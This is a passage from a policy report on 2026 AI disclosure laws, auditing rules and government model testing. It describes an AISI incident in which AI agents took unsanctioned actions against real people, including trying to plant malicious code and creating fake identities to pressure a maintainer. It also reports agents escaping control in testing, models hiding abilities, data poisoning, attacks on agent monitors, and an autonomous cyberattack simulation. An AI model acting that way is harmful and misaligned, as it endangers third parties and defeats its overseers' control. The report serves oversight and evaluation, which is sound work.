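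Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticize documents meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar choices, such as loan terms and medical consent forms. Few chatbot users will read a safety framework, but SB 53 can work without them if researchers, journalists, rival companies and the attorney general do. Fung, Graham and Weil's condition, that readers make decisions the developer cares about, is therefore more useful here.

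### Evidence from AI developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, tests what public comparison can do without a law. Each round scores companies on whether they disclose 100 items of information, on subjects from training data to risk evaluations.

| Round | Companies | Mean score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
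| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | About 40 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

Amazon's score rose from 12 to 41 between the first two rounds, so a bad score may have had some effect, but OpenAI's only rose from 48 to 49. The researchers also changed their procedure in 2024 by asking companies to submit reports. On average, each company disclosed information on about 17 items that it had not made public before, so much of the improvement came from a direct request. For 2025 the researchers revised the items and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, which makes the drop to about 40 hard to interpret too.

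The index also measures only whether companies disclose information, so a developer can score a point for describing a poor test. All three rounds came before SB 53 took effect and provide a baseline for judging the law.

Safety frameworks existed before SB 53. The legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing them "an industry best practice", though not all reported consistently. When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law in December 2025, it said that much of the content reflected practices it had followed for years. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, when it added the Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

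A company with two documents can put its enforceable promises in one and its more ambitious aims in the other. Anthropic's pledge to pause development was in its voluntary policy when the company dropped the pledge in February 2026. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, not its title, so a court might treat such a policy as part of the legal framework too, but no court has ruled on this.

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 and treated it as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. The group said that a "high" rating required safeguards against the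 model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have these in place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI could not definitively rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks without help.

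The dispute was about testing as well as wording, because OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Even on OpenAI's own reading of the wording, compliance depended on whether its proxy tests were good enough, and SB 53 sets no standard for that. The case shows that the law can turn a vague sentence in a safety framework into a public legal argument, but there is no sign that it made OpenAI test the model differently.

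The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 over this model had become public by early December 2026.

A second complaint concerned a more specific promise in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which said the company would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and pointed to its evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control. This complaint is easier to check than the first, since anyone can search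 a system card for a tier. It also suggests that OpenAI's published assessments did not yet reflect the return of manipulation to its written policy.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, but under laws older than SB 53. Its two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety, so companies already faced some liability for such statements without SB 53. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, court orders, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem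 that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

The complaint also says that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these cases would probably have gone unreported under SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

### When disclosure changes practice

Disclosure works best when everyone reports the same thing in the same unit. Readers can quickly compare restaurant grades or pounds of benzene emitted, even if inspectors are generous or factories underreport. SB 53 lets each developer define its own thresholds and tests, so readers cannot tell whether Harrow's 78% is more or less worrying than Tarn's uplift of 8 percentage points.

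Somebody whose opinion matters to the company must also use the disclosed information, and this condition partly holds. Rival researchers and watchdog groups read system cards closely, and a bank may ask for one before it buys a model. But customers mostly choose models for their price and ability, and it is not clear that OpenAI has lost any business because of a missing risk tier.

Readers also need to be able to check the claims. They can see whether a company published what it promised, as the complaint about risk tiers shows, but they can't see how hard its engineers tried to elicit dangerous abilities. Whistleblowers could reveal some of this, and the attorney general could reveal more if the office investigates under SB 53 and is willing to argue about the quality of a test.

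Finally, improving must cost the company less than the alternatives, which include paying the fine and promising less. Reporting the number of attempts or a confidence interval costs almost nothing, so SB 53 could plausibly make such reporting normal. The law could also lead a newly covered company with no framework to write one and assign staff to it. An uplift study is expensive, and a company that has never promised one gains little legal protection by running one.

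New York's office could make transparency reports easier to compare without prescribing any tests. It could require every report to state how long testing lasted, so Harrow would have to disclose that its biology test took one afternoon. It could also require reports to state how many attempts the model had, which tools it used and whether the testers had a version without safeguards.

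## Laws and pledges that call for independent auditors

A developer can state in its transparency report that testers gave a model fifty attempts at each challenge, but readers cannot check this. An auditor with access to the test logs could count the attempts. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor from 2028, California has passed two laws on who may do such work, and the largest American developers have promised to give outsiders access sooner.

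### Following a policy and being right

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own policy, or whether its claims about safety are true. Harrow AI could pass the first check and fail the second with the same model. In its framework, Harrow commits to running the 300 biology questions before every launch and delaying the launch if the model gets 95% of them right. An auditor could read the logs, confirm that the model answered 234 questions correctly (78%), and report that Harrow complied.

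Harrow also claims that its model gives novices no meaningful help with dangerous laboratory work. A second auditor tests this claim with an uplift study, in which 27 of the 50 novices who use the model succeed, compared with 12 of the 50 who don't. The uplift is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 48 points, so Harrow's claim is almost certainly false. The first auditor missed this because Harrow never promised an uplift study in its policy.

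The second kind of audit costs much more. It also depends on the auditor's judgement, for example about which harmless task can stand in for the dangerous one, so the company has more to dispute.

### Illinois: an audit every year

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It mostly follows the California and New York disclosure laws, but also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

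Law firms disagree about what the auditor must examine. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which might cover whether Harrow's claim is true. Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the whole act, plus an assessment of internal controls. Wilson Sonsini describes a narrower audit, of compliance with the section on safety frameworks. This reading is the most likely, because DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring the same thing. Akerman, writing before the governor signed the bill, said the auditors would determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols, and Harrow would pass such an audit.

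Auditors must have technical expertise in AI safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules on planning an audit, gathering evidence and staying independent. They don't cover how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, so for that auditors will have to rely on "best practices", which are still forming.

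The developer pays for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor may have no other financial interest in the company (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The auditor's report must contain recommendations as well as findings, so an auditor could write that 300 multiple-choice questions are a poor test. The public gets a "high-level summary" within 30 days.

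### California: rules for the auditors

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. SB 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with expertise in AI risk. AB 1405 creates a register that anyone who audits AI systems' compliance with state law must join. The texts are in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

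| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors examine | Most likely, compliance with the section on safety frameworks | The risks of an AI system or model | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
| Criteria | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | Methods proposed by the applicant | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist |
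| Who approves the auditor | The developer chooses one that meets the law's conditions | California's Government Operations Agency | The same agency registers auditors but does not endorse them |
| Who pays | The developer | The company being assessed may pay market rates | The company being audited may pay reasonable fees |
| Key date | Audits from 2028 | Application rules and criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

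SB 813 gives applicants unusual freedom to propose their own methods. An applicant must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use, and the agency decides whether the applicant qualifies. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required a state agency to publish safety standards, including an "advanced" one for systems that went well beyond the minimum. Under the final law, the agency considers existing standards and consults working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

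A developer that hires one of these organisations may benefit mainly in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

AB 1405 sets more detailed rules for how auditors work. Auditors must tell the state which standards they use and the basis for any claim that their procedures are accurate, reliable or valid. They must also give the audited company a report that lists any deficiencies, possible remedies, and gaps in the evidence or access they had. They must keep the supporting documents for ten years.

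### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to oversee all of this.

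Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. Desai's criticism is sound, although she runs a company that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications.

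The government has since added dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. A company without an auditor had four weeks to find one, which favours audit firms it already works with.

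### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 12 September that AI companies host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to hosting them, and OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture might also struggle to qualify as an auditor under the Illinois law, which allows no financial interest beyond the audit fee.

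On 15 October Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

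Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. A middle tier of evaluators receives more information than SecureBio and can publish without permission.

METR's staff can check whether Anthropic's safety claims are true, which the Illinois audit probably won't do, but no law requires Anthropic to continue the arrangement. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* described OpenAI's plan in October as a promise, and public evidence that evaluators have since started working inside the company is hard to find.

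### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which more than 40 researchers published in January 2026, is the most detailed proposal for what such audits should involve. It recommends that auditors verify companies' claims and compare their practices with regulations, industry best practice and the companies' own policies. Several of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, so they have some stake in auditing becoming more common.

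The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. Auditors need more access at higher levels.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors look at risks across the whole company.
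- **AAL-3** would let auditors take still less for granted.
- **AAL-4** would let them rule out any deception by the company that could materially affect the result.

The researchers recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible today.

At AAL-1, an auditor could test the model that Harrow supplied and review Harrow's account of its safeguards. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the engineer, read the minutes of the launch meeting and inspect training records. Methods exist for all of these checks, and METR's access at Anthropic looks close to AAL-2. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that Harrow had not forged the logs or trained a second model in secret. That would probably require accounting for all of Harrow's computing power, and nobody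 yet has a proven way to do this without exposing trade secrets.

The proposal also recommends that audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A yearly audit like Illinois's fits this recommendation poorly, because a developer that releases a model every three months would release four between audits.

### What auditors will want from researchers

Auditors need tests that other people can repeat. Suppose one auditor reports that Tarn's model solves 40% of a set of hacking exercises, and another reports 65% because they gave the model better tools. Tarn will cite the lower figure, and a court or customer will not know which to believe. Research that shows how much tools and repeated attempts change a score would let both auditors defend their work. Model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted flaws, would also help, because auditors could check whether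 their tests find those flaws.

AB 1405 strengthens this demand because auditors must give a basis for any claim that their procedures are valid, and validating procedures takes research. SB 813 could spread the results, since designated organisations must send the state a yearly summary of their methods.

The same pressure may favour whatever is easiest to document. An auditor can prove from a log that Harrow ran its 300 questions, but whether Harrow's elicitation was good enough is a matter of opinion, which the auditor may have to defend against the client's lawyers. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described this tendency across British public services in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of its work, and that organisations change their work to make it easier to audit.

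Disclosure laws already give AI developers' lawyers a reason to delete ambitious commitments from their frameworks, and annual audits could lead developers to replace vague commitments with precise but trivial ones. A promise to run 300 questions is safer for the company than a promise to search for unknown risks, because an auditor can confirm within an hour that the company kept it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could become a checkbox exercise and recommends that auditors set their own metrics instead of validating the company's. SB 813 allows this, but a developer can still hire the organisation with the easiest tests.

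### Independence, competence and rotation

A ban on fees that depend on the audit's result removes only the crudest conflict of interest, because a company can still hire another auditor the next year. There are few large AI developers, so losing one as a client could be serious for an auditor. For example, an auditor with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a direct test of this problem in 2013. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and some of their measurements were rechecked. These auditors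 were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

This is strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their auditors, as Illinois does. The evidence may apply less well to AI, because an inspector can check a chimney reading by measuring again, while experts may honestly disagree about a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body that can revoke their accreditation.

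Auditors can also depend on developers for more than payment. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. A non-profit could hardly pay that much for every incident.

Competent auditors are also scarce. Desai distinguishes between technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. She argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. AB 1405 requires each audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, but it treats licensed accountants as meeting its competence and independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. That could bring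 in experienced auditors quickly, though many of them will never have tested a model.

The people who best understand AI companies have often worked for them. AB 1405 bars individuals from auditing a company's work if they were materially responsible for that work as an employee in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their part in it ends.

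Neither California law limits how many years an auditor can work for the same company. In American financial auditing, the partner in charge of a public company's audit must step down after five years, so that familiarity does not make the auditor lenient. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised a related objection to METR's arrangement with Anthropic. Anthropic had compared METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams with rotating staff, whereas six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

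A drawback of rotation is that new auditors need time to learn how a company trains and tests its models. If Illinois made developers change audit firms every few years, some might have to choose between a firm that knows little about AI and one that already does other business with them. Rotating individuals within one organisation would avoid that choice, but it would require many more trained evaluators than METR has placed at Anthropic.

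## Testing of models by government institutes

The government institutes that test AI models in Britain and the United States depend on invitations from developers, as METR does when it tests models inside Anthropic. The institutes can't demand a model or stop its release, but both were testing unreleased models in 2024, before the AI Act's duties applied to anyone.

### The two institutes

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and narrowed its work to serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts AISI's staff at roughly 100 and its government funding at £360 million. The institute's American counterpart will receive about $10 million this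 year, though the two funding figures may cover different periods.

President Biden's administration set up the American institute within NIST, also in November 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on American competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its published work carries the older name.

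Testing for dangerous abilities continued after both changes. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks its evaluations will focus on. It also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments among the centre's tasks, so staff may have mixed feelings about helping the EU's AI Office.

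CAISI's predecessor signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. In Britain, AISI works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under those companies' wider agreements with the government. AISI also formed research partnerships with Google DeepMind in late 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026.

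These agreements give testers access that ordinary customers don't have. Developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This helps testers find out whether a model that would normally refuse to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) is able to write one. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where government specialists can use secret knowledge about weapons or hacking. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

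Neither institute licenses models. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that AISI does not approve or ban models, and NIST says one purpose of CAISI's agreements is "voluntary product improvements".

### How a test can change what a company does

A company is most likely to act when testers show it a specific fault. AISI's red team attacks the safeguards of new models and passes its findings to the developer. Its leader, Xander Davies, said that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI's engineers had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic wrote in the same month that a finding from one of the institutes had led it to restructure part of its safeguards.

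These accounts are fairly strong evidence that the testing caused the repairs, because the companies knew what they had changed and had no obvious reason to credit the institutes falsely. But no published term of the agreements requires companies to repair faults before releasing a model. A company can also repair faults without adopting a new testing method. Harrow AI could fix every fault that an institute found in its model and still test the next one with 300 multiple-choice questions.

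Shared test designs could have a more lasting effect. In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, and later added dozens of ready-made tests. Inspect includes working code for giving a model tools and scoring its answers, so a company that uses it can run a demanding test with less engineering of its own. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft said it would develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows with CAISI for adversarial testing, and would apply the lessons to how it designs, tests and deploys its systems. The announcement describes planned work and doesn't show whether Microsoft's testers have changed what they do.

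In joint exercises, company staff learn a method by using it alongside the institute. AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. Their results, published in October 2025, suggested that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. In July 2026 AISI reported early lessons from attacking the internal systems that leading AI companies use to monitor AI agents for misbehaviour. Such exercises can cover parts of a company's safety work that a test of the finished model would miss.

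Common reporting makes results comparable. The two national institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has published key practices for testing. In autumn 2026 NIST also announced key practices from CAISSI on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. Developers also have some interest in this work. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American tests. A developer that prepares the same model for two different testing regimes duplicates work and may then have to explain two different scores.

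### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI built "The Last Ones" to measure whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. Most hacking exercises test one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a website. In this simulation, the model starts with access to a company's network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The network has about 20 computers in four separate segments. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish.

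Testers record how many steps the model completes and whether it finishes. They normally allow up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and this limit greatly affects the results. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. With 100 million, Opus 4.6 reached 16.

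| Model | Results published | Complete attacks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

AISI published the April results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and the May results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that by then four publicly released closed models (which users can't download) had also completed the attack. The two best succeeded in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts.

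Ten attempts are too few to show small differences reliably. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. For 6 of 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be due to chance, judging by this measure alone. However, the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, an attack on industrial equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

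The average number of steps uses more of the data, because an attempt that stops at step 30 counts for more than one that stops at step 5. Individual attempts can still vary widely around the average. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps included three complete attacks, so its other seven attempts must have averaged about 18.

A model that completes the simulated attack may still be unable to break into a well-run bank, because the simulated network has no defenders, was built with a route to the final target, and doesn't penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside the network, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. CAISI used the same test on Kimi K3 and stated its conclusion in almost the same words.

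The test is already becoming too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 of its 32 steps in July 2026. AISI has announced harder simulations with monitoring and active defences, and may need them soon. In February, it estimated from a narrower set of tests that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded that trend.

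CAISI, another government tester, is the clearest case of an organisation taking up the simulation. AISI's and CAISI's accounts of the results do not mention any developer adding the simulation to its own routine testing, or delaying or restricting a model because of a score. A developer could improve its disclosure by quoting AISI's result in a system card without changing its own tests.

It has not been shown that developers use the simulation in their own testing or release decisions, and the decision about Mythos Preview does not settle the question. Anthropic chose not to release the model to the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI published its results six days after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic may have seen some of them earlier, but its stated concern does not depend on them.

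### When AISI's own tests went wrong

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent had been trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

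AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The 21% figure is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would take such actions elsewhere, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used its accounts.

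AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would, which means they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the intended scope. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

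Strong elicitation was part of the cause. Testers who follow the EU Code's advice to match what realistic attackers could do will tend to remove safeguards and provide tools. AISI says such settings have been common in evaluations of advanced models. An institute that spreads its methods through open software and joint exercises can also spread their weaknesses. A company that had copied AISI's approach to elicitation in early July would have needed better containment than AISI had.

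AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It was able to resume most evaluation work by 1 October, after tightening internet access, introducing live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI could not have corrected its published method in two months if the method had been set by law, but outsiders had little say in whether its original precautions were good enough.

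### Access, time and secrecy

AISI's access to models depends on American companies and, increasingly, on the American government. In April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview. By September, Anthropic had told AISI that nobody outside the United States had access to a later model, Mythos 5.1.

Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The companies launched the models on 22 September, so the public could use them before AISI had tested them. A senior American official described the request as the policy for every new frontier model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

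In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also quotes his warning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Testers who do get access may have little time. When the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, they called their findings preliminary because time and resources had been limited. They published their assessment of Kimi K3 one week after its release. The way Moonshot hosted the model allowed them to run only some of their tests, so CAISI estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. On CAISI's logarithmic scale for overall ability,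 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 20% chance of success to about 71%. A wide margin of error on that scale can therefore cover models with very different abilities.

Much of the work also stays secret. At one stage Raconteur counted only two detailed AISI evaluations of named models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although AISI had tested 22 others that it did not name. AISI has published far more named results in 2026. Secrecy is sensible when a report would teach people how to defeat a safeguard, but it also protects a company that ignored the advice, because readers cannot check whether the next version of an unnamed model was better.

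The institutes need to stay on good terms with the companies they test, because a tester that publishes an embarrassing result could lose early access to the next model. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and AISI did name Anthropic and OpenAI in its incident report. But AISI now describes its role cautiously. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements, and hopes to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards.

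### Test facilities in Brussels and an appeal in Paris

The European Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. etailment, citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but has given no details of the models involved. The facilities could make a considerable difference because the AI Office, unlike the British testers, can demand access to a model. However, the British testers have more experience, and the AI Office would still need people who can run such tests.

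A wider agreement followed on 9 November 2026, when governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed an appeal organised by President Emmanuel Macron in Paris. The companies agreed to share information about known risks and to provide ways of interrupting their models. Under the appeal, evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

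According to Libnanews (2026), the French presidency's statement includes no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. The public directory is the most promising part of the appeal, since it could make it much easier to see which models have had outside tests. Its value will depend on who decides which results are too sensitive to publish.

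### Has voluntary testing moved methods faster than law?

AISI has evaluated advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This voluntary testing began 21 months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect and 33 months before the Commission could enforce them. The institutes can also replace a test as soon as it becomes too easy, whereas the AI Office has promised to review the Code only every two years.

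The evidence favours voluntary testing over the Code as a way to get safeguards repaired. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described changes that followed from the institutes' findings, and neither has published an equally specific account of a change made because of the Code. The evidence does not clearly favour either route for improving evaluation methods. The institutes have invented and shared demanding tests, but there is little evidence that developers now run those tests themselves. Unlike voluntary testing, the law also applies to companies that would never invite a tester, and it continues to apply when relations are bad.

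Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. The replies to the AI Office's August question about evaluators' recommendations may show which recommendations led to changes. Test logs would show whether engineers reused an institute's method on the next model without a government tester involved.

Researchers could also use the different starting dates to estimate the agreements' effect. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing by the American institute in August 2024, while Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. If elicitation improved at Microsoft and xAI soon after they joined, but not at similar companies outside the scheme, that would be evidence that the agreements helped. New state laws and the White House accord also affected these companies in 2026, so researchers would need to separate those effects from the effect of the agreements.

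The disruption of late 2026 offers another way to check whether developers had adopted AISI's methods. AISI suspended its riskiest cyber tests for about two months and, for some new models, had to wait for American approval. Developers that had truly adopted the methods would have kept running comparable tests during that time, with their own staff and at their own expense. Weaker testing while AISI was absent would show that they had not.

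## How regulators' needs affect research topics and funding

AI rules can also change what researchers study. A regulator that has to judge developers' tests needs expertise and tests of its own, and can pay researchers to supply them. Other researchers may choose a topic because a law has made it useful.

### What the AI Office is buying

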